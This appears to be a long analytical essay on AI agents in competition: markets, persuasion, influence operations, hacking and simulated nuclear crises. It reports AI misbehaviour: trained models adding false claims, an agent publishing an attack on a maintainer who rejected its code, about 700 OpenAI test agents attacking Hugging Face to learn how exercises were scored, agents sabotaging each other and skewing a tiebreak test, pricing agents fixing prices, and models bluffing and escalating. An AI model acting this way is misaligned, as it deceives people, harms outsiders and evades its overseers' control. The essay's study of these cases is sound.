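A rival could also exploit a weakness that many agents share. The same newspaper article describes a test by researchers at the University of Liechtenstein, who built ten trading models that used language models to read the news. The researchers fooled all ten by altering headlines in ways people would hardly notice, such as by replacing letters with near-identical characters. In the worst case, tampering with news about one stock on one day cut a model's return over 14 months by about 18 percentage points.

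### Do market brakes work?

Brokers and exchanges have several ways to stop automated trading. A pre-trade limit blocks an order before it reaches the exchange, for instance if it would take the firm's total position past a cap. A kill switch cancels a firm's outstanding orders and prevents it from sending more. A circuit breaker halts or slows trading when prices move past a preset limit.

The Flash Crash provides some evidence that circuit breakers can help. At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's software paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. The pause was too short for people to investigate, but long enough to interrupt the loop between the programs. But it covered only the futures, and many individual shares kept falling.

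American exchanges later introduced halts for individual shares, which caused new problems. On 24 August 2015 there were 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds. Traders couldn't tell what a fund was worth while some of the shares it held weren't trading, and some funds fell far below the value of their holdings. In March 2020, trading halted across the whole American stock market on four days. It resumed each time, though nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

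A circuit breaker can also speed up the fall it is meant to prevent, because traders who expect a halt try to sell before it comes. In January 2016 China introduced a breaker that paused trading when shares fell 5 per cent and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. On 7 January the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The authorities suspended the breaker after four trading days.

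A working pre-trade limit would have suited Knight better than a market-wide halt, because the fault lay in one firm. An SEC rule had already required brokers for a year to have controls that blocked erroneous orders and orders beyond preset capital limits, but Knight hadn't complied. The firm agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule, far less than the $460 million it had lost.

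None of these brakes is well suited to the behaviour in the simulations. Speculators who collude by trading less don't produce the sudden price movements or oversized orders that trigger a brake. A bubble might trigger one only when it bursts, and the planning agents could already have sold by then.

Danielsson (2024) proposes that the authorities match the speed of private AI systems by building their own, linking them directly to financial firms' systems and setting up emergency facilities that act automatically. These facilities would let help arrive in time, but firms' agents could learn what triggers them and take more risk. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, proposes separating markets so that people could still trade if they no longer understood what the agents were doing. This fallback would work in a crisis only if it had enough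 buyers and sellers, who may not stay if trading with agents is cheaper.

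## How do agents compete to influence what people believe?

Researchers fooled ten trading models by altering the headlines the models read, without having to trade against them. Firms, political campaigns and governments have long competed in a similar way over what people read and believe, and AI agents can now do much of the work. They may compete for sales, votes or attention, or for a place in the answers of other AI systems, since many people now ask chatbots their questions. Rival campaigns try to rebut the message, and social media platforms try to find and remove fake accounts.

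### One cycle of a campaign

Suppose a campaign group wants voters to oppose a new airport. Its agent picks an audience, such as parents who live under the flight path, and writes several versions of a message, some about noise and some about cost. It posts them, counts the clicks and replies each version gets, and models the next batch on the most successful one. If a rival group rebuts the noise argument well, the agent can switch to cost.

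An agent can write new versions of a message for almost nothing, but it needs an audience to compare them. If 2.0 per cent of people click on one version and 2.4 per cent on another, the agent has to show each version to about 21,000 people to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A small campaign may never reach that many people, so it has reason to test its messages on simulated people first. Clicks are also a poor measure of belief, because people click on things that annoy them.

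Researchers disagree about how much more persuasive a message becomes when it is tailored to its reader. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts two studies. In a 2024 study by Matz and co-authors, messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. In a 2025 study led by Kobi Hackenburg, tailoring had only small effects, and the number of facts in the message mattered more.

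### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran this cycle with a simulated audience. They warn of a race to the bottom, in which firms improve their own results at society's expense. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

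For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people with different personas, who each commented on both messages and chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the messages the majority preferred. In a second version, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

The table shows how the models trained with text feedback did against their untrained versions on new material. GPT-4o judged which messages were false or misleading.

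| Task and model | Share of contests won | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content increased in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The campaign statements also used populist rhetoric more often, and the posts more often encouraged harmful behaviour.

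El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as 188.6 per cent more disinformation in Qwen's posts, which is the rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent in the table. Their abstract also pairs gains in sales and votes with increases in harmful content from a different model or training method, so it is safer to compare figures for one model at a time.

Those figures don't show that a model had to mislead people to win. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more successful, while Llama's posts won more often and became more accurate. Some of the increase in misleading claims may come from the training itself, since a model that learns from its own livelier messages may stick less closely to the source. Training another copy on messages picked at random would help show how much of the increase comes from this effect.

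The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people in the one case that El and Zou tested. Participants compared sales pitches by Llama before and after training, and preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent), almost the same as the 55.9 per cent in the simulation. A campaign without a large audience might therefore learn a good deal from simulated people, at least about which product description sounds better.

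### AI against expert persuaders

El and Zou compared models with one another, while *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people who persuade for a living or for sport. Researchers from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and two other universities ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026.

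In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. Most of the human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time.

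| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | about 13 points |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made 54 per cent more checkable claims, but the gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

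The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

Across 13 groups of persuaders, those that made more claims shifted opinions more, and the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the volume of information explains much of the AI's advantage. It can't explain all of it, because the coached debaters were as persuasive as the slowed-down AI while making fewer than five claims per conversation, a figure inferred from the reported increase.

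Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had made things up. A persuader who invents facts therefore risks little during the conversation, though an opponent might expose the false claims later.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

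Most of these effects faded. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people rated the policies a second time, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

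### What a private conversation leaves out

The participants in these experiments had agreed to talk, were paid for it, and heard from only one side. In an election, a voter may ignore the message, ask a friend about it, or hear the opposite case from a rival's equally capable agent. The experiments don't show whether two such agents would cancel out each other's influence, or whether the one that reached the voter more often would win.

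The number of people a campaign reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is. If one in a hundred people contacted stays for a full conversation, a 13-point shift among those who stay moves the average for everyone contacted by 0.13 points, before the effect fades at all. A weaker message that everyone sees could move the average more. But an AI system can hold thousands of conversations at once, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns already use AI to exchange texts with voters.

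Cheap persuasion could help a small charity compete with a rich one, or it could help whoever can afford to use the best model and contact the most people. Even if both sides had the same models, the companies that build them could favor one side by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

### Operations that AI companies have caught

Some of the evidence on covert campaigns comes from companies whose models the operators used. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its nine influence cases originated in Russia, Iran, Turkey and several other regions, according to WDBO, an American radio station. Some groups created hundreds of accounts that looked like ordinary people's and used them to promote one political view for a week.

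The Insider's *Claude использовали для выпуска материалов Russia Today, Sputnik и РИА «Новости»* summarises the Russian cases. Staff and contractors of state media used Claude much as a newsroom uses editors. One of them, whom Anthropic describes as a former chief editor of Sputnik Moldova, used it to turn Romanian and Moldovan reports into Russian articles that several outlets published. He also used it to spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu before Moldova's September 2025 election.

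In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking user had Claude write pro-Russian and anti-French material for a local radio station and remove signs that AI had written it. Claude also drafted employment contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and the user asked it which staff to dismiss.

CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that people working within or for Iranian propaganda institutions ran three accounts that used Claude to make posts look like independent news. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company banned. Private operators also sell such services. Candid.Technology's *Anthropic's Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas* describes an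 influence-for-hire case from early 2025 in which at least four campaigns used one network of fake personas. The operators kept records of each persona's traits and past exchanges, and instructed the accounts to respond with humour or sarcasm when called bots.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of more autonomous operations in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on Africa, builds on their work and defines a swarm as several AI agents that keep partly stable identities, share information, adapt to the response and pursue a common goal with some autonomy. A person using AI to run many accounts doesn't meet that definition, and neither do the Russian media cases, in which people assigned and placed the articles. The persona network comes closer because its accounts kept stable identities, but its operators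 may still have made the important decisions. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) likewise describes AI as typically supplementing ordinary websites and social media accounts.

These counts of accounts and cases don't measure influence. Anthropic is highly confident that Russian state outlets published or broadcast the material its model had helped to write, but that doesn't show that anybody believed it. Hundreds of fake accounts may have mostly reached each other. To measure an effect, researchers would have to compare people who saw the posts with similar people who didn't. The persuasion experiments made such comparisons, but only among people who were paid for their attention.

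The number of known cases also depends on who is looking for them. Anthropic says it can sometimes detect an operation while people are still building it, whereas platforms see only the finished posts. Operators can avoid an AI developer's monitoring by running an open model on their own computers.

### An agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, after he rejected its code. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, ran on the open-source agent software OpenClaw and had submitted a change meant to make the library slightly faster. Shambaugh turned it down because matplotlib requires human involvement in new code and because the maintainers had reserved the task for beginners to learn on.

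The agent then published a 1,100-word post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and gatekeeping. It replied to the rejection with a link to the post (Willison, 2026). According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, this happened eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity.

The agent's owner later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. The owner had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about it. When it reported comments from other people, the owner usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's instructions called it a "scientific programming God" and told it not to back down, but did not tell it to attack anyone. The owner denies ordering the post or reading it beforehand, but left the agent running for six days afterwards. The owner had also switched between models from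 several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that its owner ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human wrote it. Nobody can check the owner's account. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* notes that on Moltbook, a social network for agents, people had recently passed off their own activity as impressive AI behaviour.

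If the agent was trying to get its code accepted, the attack failed. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to justify accepting the change from anyone. But some readers took the agent's side. Shambaugh estimates that they wrote about a quarter of the comments he saw, usually where someone had linked to the agent's blog rather than his reply. His estimate is an impression of people who chose to comment, so it is weak evidence about readers in general.

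### Publishing and checking

Shambaugh was unusually well prepared because he already knew that his critic was an AI agent and how such agents worked, but he still spent hours that day writing his reply. He thinks the agent researched and wrote its posts faster than a human could have by hand.

The persuasion study gives a rough idea of how much longer it takes to check claims than to publish them. The AI made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation. If a reader needed five minutes to check each one, checking them all would take about three hours. Before coaching, the debaters made about three claims per conversation, which the same reader could check in 15 minutes.

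Software can check claims too. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to extract the claims from every persuader's messages and search the web for evidence. On the social network X, people bring the chatbot Grok into political arguments, sometimes to check a claim. Automated checking might keep pace with automated writing where reliable sources exist, but a web search can't establish why a maintainer rejected a piece of code. A correction also has to reach the people who saw the original claim, and many readers who went straight to the agent's blog may never have seen Shambaugh's.

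### A place in AI answers

When people ask an AI system whom to believe or what to buy, a campaign can try to influence what the system reads. Suppose an assistant searches for office chairs, reads a handful of pages and recommends three models. The maker of a fourth loses the sale, and the buyer never learns that its chair exists. The maker's agent could publish pages that assistants are likely to find and quote, or get other sites to repeat its claims. It could also hide a command in a page that the assistant will read, which is a form of prompt injection, a technique one agent used in the MIT negotiation contest.

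Repeating a claim across several outlets could be especially effective. In the Sputnik Moldova case, Anthropic concluded that passing one report through several outlets made it look independently confirmed. An AI system that counts sources without tracing where they got their information could make the same mistake as a human reader.

Blocking AI systems from a page is also risky. Shambaugh's blog blocks programs that collect text for AI. The news site Ars Technica withdrew an article about his dispute with the agent and apologised, admitting that an AI tool had fabricated quotations attributed to him. Shambaugh suspects that the tool invented them because it couldn't open his blog. People who block AI systems keep control of their text, but the systems may then answer questions about them using what their opponents have published.

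## What happens when agents attack, defend and share computer systems?

A command hidden in a web page can make somebody else's agent work against its owner, which is close to hacking. People who attack computer networks try to take control of the machines themselves, and both they and the defenders now use agents. Agents have also attacked a company's systems and sabotaged one another when no principal had asked them to.

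### The race between exploit and repair

Most software contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider read data or take control. Security specialists call such a mistake a vulnerability and a working way to use it an exploit. Once people learn of a vulnerability, attackers race to develop an exploit before defenders can write, test and install a repair, called a patch.

Suppose an attacker needs ten days to develop an exploit, and a company needs seven days to test a patch before installing it. The company finishes with three days to spare. If an agent cuts the attacker's time to one hour and the company changes nothing, its system is open to attack for six days and 23 hours.

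These numbers are made up, and real times vary from one vulnerability to the next. If both times follow exponential distributions, a standard model of random waiting, the attacker wins with probability

R/(R + E),

where R is the average time to repair and E the average time to exploit. With R at seven days, this is 41 per cent when E is ten days and over 99 per cent when E is one hour. An agent that writes patches instantly would barely change the second figure, because testing would still take a week.

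Companies have good reasons to test patches before installing them, because a patch can slow down or break the program it is meant to repair. Knight Capital's losses began with a botched update. But the pressure to patch quickly is growing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now tells organisations to deal with vulnerabilities in hours instead of days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

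### Contests for machines

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the first all-machine hacking tournament in August 2016. DARPA (2016) cited analysts' estimates that software flaws took an average of ten months to find and patch. The agency wanted machines to do this in seconds. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* describes seven systems competing on an isolated network, running software that was new to all of them. Each had to patch its own flaws, find its opponents' flaws and keep its programs working.

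The winning system, Mayhem, didn't install every patch immediately. In IEEE Spectrum's *Mayhem, the Machine That Finds Software Vulnerabilities, Then Patches Them*, David Brumley, who led the company that built it, explains that a patch could slow a program so much that waiting was better. A separate part of Mayhem decided whether to patch or wait. Patching therefore had a drawback even with no human testers involved. Mayhem crashed after round 40 of nearly 100 but still won because its lead was so large. It then entered a contest against human hackers, and DARPA's programme manager said he would be shocked if it didn't finish last.

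DARPA's next tournament, the AI Cyber Challenge, ended in August 2025. Seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code, based on real open-source software, for 63 flaws that the organisers had planted. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), up from 37 and 25 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. The average patch took 45 minutes, and each task cost about $152.

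Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second, notes that the rules prohibited human interaction. But the totals combine the results of all seven systems, so a company running only one would probably have found fewer flaws. Unlike Mayhem and its rivals, these systems raced to find and patch flaws without having to defend against one another's attacks.

### Who gains when both sides have agents?

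Defenders can search their own software before attackers do, and a patch protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic gave 45 agents running its Claude Mythos Preview model a shared forum and asked them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The group found 266. Agents that worked separately, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 with about a quarter as much computation. Roughly half of the group's finds were outside the code assigned to the separate agents, and within that code the two methods were about equally efficient.

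Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared on both lists, so the group had found 57 per cent of the separate agents' 21. The group found about 133 vulnerabilities in that part of the code. If that was also 57 per cent of the total, there were about 230, with some 90 on neither list. This is my own rough estimate, and it is probably too low, because both searches will tend to find the vulnerabilities that are easiest to find. An attacker who searches differently could therefore find vulnerabilities that even a thorough defender has missed.

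A long list of vulnerabilities also creates work. If a maintainer needs four hours to check and repair each one, 266 will take about six months. Automatic patches would help, but somebody still has to decide whether to trust them.

Attackers don't have to keep the target's software running, and they may need only one way in. Suppose a network has ten vulnerabilities, any of which would let an attacker in, and the defender independently repairs each in time with probability 0.68, the share of vulnerabilities that the systems patched in DARPA's contest. The chance of repairing all ten is about 2 per cent. If the probability for each were 0.95, the chance would still be only about 60 per cent.

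But breaking into a system is usually just the start. An intruder may need dozens of further steps to reach anything valuable, and each step gives the defender a chance to notice. If a security team has a 5 per cent chance of spotting each of 32 steps, the intruder finishes unnoticed only 19 per cent of the time. Agents that watch a network may therefore help a defender more than agents that write patches.

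I don't think the outcome will be the same for all defenders. A firm that can update its software within hours and has people or agents watching its network could gain an advantage over attackers, but an energy company with decades-old equipment may have no patch to install. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that many such systems were built before anyone planned to connect them to the internet.

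### A spying campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group tried to break into about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Its targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Over the next ten days Anthropic investigated, banned accounts and warned the organisations affected.

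Anthropic claims the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. At the peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several a second. Anthropic first wrote thousands a second and corrected this a day later. The operators therefore made a few large decisions but couldn't have reviewed the individual actions.

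Several experts doubted the claim. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen calls the operation a hybrid, closer to advanced automation than to true autonomy. She notes that people apparently had to correct Claude's errors. Anthropic reports that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University finds much of the account plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, considers the attacks trivial but is alarmed that the AI largely coordinated them.

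Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack* reports that the estimate is based on the operation's pace, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. Anthropic can see only what passes through its own models, so if the operators did other work elsewhere, the AI's true share was lower. The AI's share of the work also doesn't show how much control people had. Choosing thirty targets might take a person an afternoon, but everything the AI did afterwards depended on that choice.

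### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how far agents get without an operator. It runs them in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, contains a 32-step attack on a company's network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. AISI then built harder ranges and published results for the hardest, Zero Energy, on 1 December.

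| Range and date of report | Model | Runs in which the model reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
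| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI points out that the May results for Mythos Preview came from a later version of the same model, so a model can improve a lot without a new release.

Zero Energy has much stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the designers spent five months designing, building and securing it, and that a model solved it the first time they used it. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, while the older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429.

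The ranges leave out much of what protects a real company. The Last Ones had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, and no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and that the testers turned off one of Windows' own protections. They also disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.

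A configuration error also helped the models. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes the institute's admission that the agents started with more access to internal systems than it had intended, though without login details. The test therefore shows more about taking over a network from inside than about breaking into one.

The missing security team seems to me the most important gap. Fifteen hours gives people time to respond if they notice something. The NCSC's Peter Haigh likewise says the result isn't evidence that a model could evade a capable team. But he thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks, and AISI calls its findings a floor because better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

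### Old weaknesses, found faster

Real attackers have succeeded with much less. Since September 2026 the NCSC has seen a significant increase in attacks that use autonomous tools, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Some organisations suffered break-ins or lost services. The attackers used software made for testing a company's own defences and ran it on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. They didn't need new vulnerabilities because they could exploit simple weaknesses that organisations had neglected for years and that a tool can now find within minutes, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*.

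The victims in these cases had been vulnerable for years and weren't waiting for a patch, so the race between exploit and repair describes their situation poorly. They may have been safe only because nobody thought them worth searching. Suppose one attack in a hundred on small firms brings in $20,000, an average of $200 per attempt. An attacker who spends $500 of labour on each attempt loses money, but one who uses an agent that costs $10 per attempt makes an average of $190. Cheap agents can thus make it profitable to attack firms that weren't worth attacking before, even if the agents are no more skilful than the people they replace.

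NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly predicts that AI will probably not change what attackers want, but is highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and to let them work on a larger scale. It is hard to say how much of this has already happened. According to ITPro, the agency received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, 80 of them nationally significant. Those figures cover attacks with and without AI, and stop just before the increase.

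### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises to measure their skill, and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

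METR concluded that the attack's main purpose was to find out how the exercises were automatically scored, rather than to steal the answers. Many of the agents had exercises that were unintentionally impossible to solve, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway.

The message board started on 8 July and the attack on 11 July. Activity dropped after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, nine days after the attack began and about a week after most of the activity had stopped. OpenAI later paused some of its training.

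The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports no evidence so far that any of them tried to report or stop it. This gives developers little reason to expect that some agents will raise the alarm about others. But the record is incomplete. METR's investigators spent six days on site, lacked some of the agents' messages, and relied on often unreliable AI agents to read the rest.

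Neither company sought this conflict. OpenAI wanted to measure its models, and Hugging Face wanted to keep intruders out. These aims conflicted only when the agents looked inside Hugging Face's systems for a way to score better.

### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic tested how agents handle conflict by giving them incompatible tasks. In each run, three copies of one Claude model shared a machine, and each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, so they could not all succeed. None knew at the start that the others existed. Each run lasted up to four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs for each model.

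Every model Anthropic tested soon assumed the other agents were deliberately obstructing it. The agents began to sabotage each other's work and protect their own, and became more aggressive as the conflict went on. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups. Runs ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, or by truce if all agreed on a solution, and the remaining runs never settled.

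With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. But in some of the Mythos 5 runs, one agent had first locked the others out, then reversed this before they made peace. Anthropic doesn't regard the more capable models as simply more cooperative, since they can also use force sooner.

Agents that reached a truce had typically worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. Many apologised, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to step in. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents instead held a tournament to see which programming language gave the fastest program. The agent assigned to Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents gave up their tasks.

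That truce saved the shared program, but two of the three agents had abandoned their instructions after a contest that one side had tried to skew in its own favor. A principal might not be happy with that outcome. Agreements between agents can also harm outsiders, as when Anthropic's pricing agents used a private channel to fix minimum prices.

The researchers built the conflict into the experiment, so the results do not estimate how often agents fight or make peace in ordinary use. Anthropic says only that behaviour it had seen in a real deployment inspired the test. The cause of the truces is also unclear. A LessWrong post on Anthropic's results suggests the company may have deliberately trained Mythos 5 to cooperate.

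Copies of one model tend to act alike, so an agent that offers peace to another copy will often get a similar offer back, but a model from another company might accept the offer and keep fighting. Anthropic's agents also had a misunderstanding to clear up, because none of them had been instructed to harm the others. By contrast, an agent that spies for a state and an agent that guards the state's target have conflicting goals, and learning more about those goals would give them no reason to stop.

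## Do agents acting for rival states escalate a crisis?

Governments could also use agents for larger decisions than whom to spy on, such as how to respond to a rival's troop movements or threats. In a book chapter that shares its title with Gans's paper, *AI as Strategist* (2026), Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND imagines most states doing this, so that agents strategise mainly against other agents.

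Mazarr had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini work through strategic scenarios and react to each other's moves. He expects from these trials that agents will trade dozens of moves a day, constantly probing for an advantage. He warns that even models that recognize the danger can escalate towards conflict, while leaders hesitate to take back control of an exchange they can no longer follow. He also thinks leaders may never hand over strategy completely, because they are too arrogant and too unsure of the outcome. He calls his evidence anecdotal because he used only a few models and scenarios.

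Dozens of moves a day is slow compared with trading on a stock exchange. At 36 a day, a duty officer would have 40 minutes to read each move, but a government could hardly debate each one. President Kennedy's advisers held 43 hours of recorded meetings during the Cuban missile crisis. Agents making 36 moves a day would make about 65 in that time.

### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026) ran a more systematic test in *AI Arms and Influence*. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

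Every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The signal and action didn't have to match, so a model could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time and saw each other's choices only afterwards.

The 30 possible actions formed a ladder, an idea Payne took from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Eight were concessions, up to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. The other 21 rose from a diplomatic protest to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. When one side chose an action at the nuclear levels, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident would move the action one to three steps higher, and only that side would know it was an accident.

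A side won outright if it got five points ahead in territory. Nine games could last up to 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at the deadline won.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% | 64% | 79% |
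| Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |
| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |

The "games won" row excludes matches between copies, while the other rows include them. Tactical weapons are meant for the battlefield, and strategic weapons threaten the enemy's homeland.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly, though models did sometimes reduce the level of violence. The mildest action any model took was the return to starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of all choices.

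Claude usually did what it had signalled while the stakes were low. At the nuclear levels it mostly went further than it had signalled, and its opponents failed to adjust. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate against it. It crossed the tactical threshold in every game with a deadline. In one of these, Claude was almost four points ahead on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won outright, making up nearly nine points in at most two turns.

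Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 showed restraint because its training on human feedback would have rewarded peaceful-sounding answers, and that the prospect of certain defeat can override that restraint. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

### What the rules rewarded

The scoring explains part of these results. Each turn, the side that chose the higher step on the ladder gained territory, and it gained more when the gap was bigger. A more restrained state therefore lost ground almost automatically. The models saw descriptions of the actions without their numerical values, but they could see how the territory changed. An all-out nuclear attack could win the game, unless both sides launched one on the same turn. Fighting wore down both armies, but civilian deaths did not affect the score.

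The win rates therefore measure how well each model's play suited this scoring. GPT-5.2's losses in the long games don't show that restraint would fail between real states, whose leaders might accept losing a border district to avoid a nuclear war.

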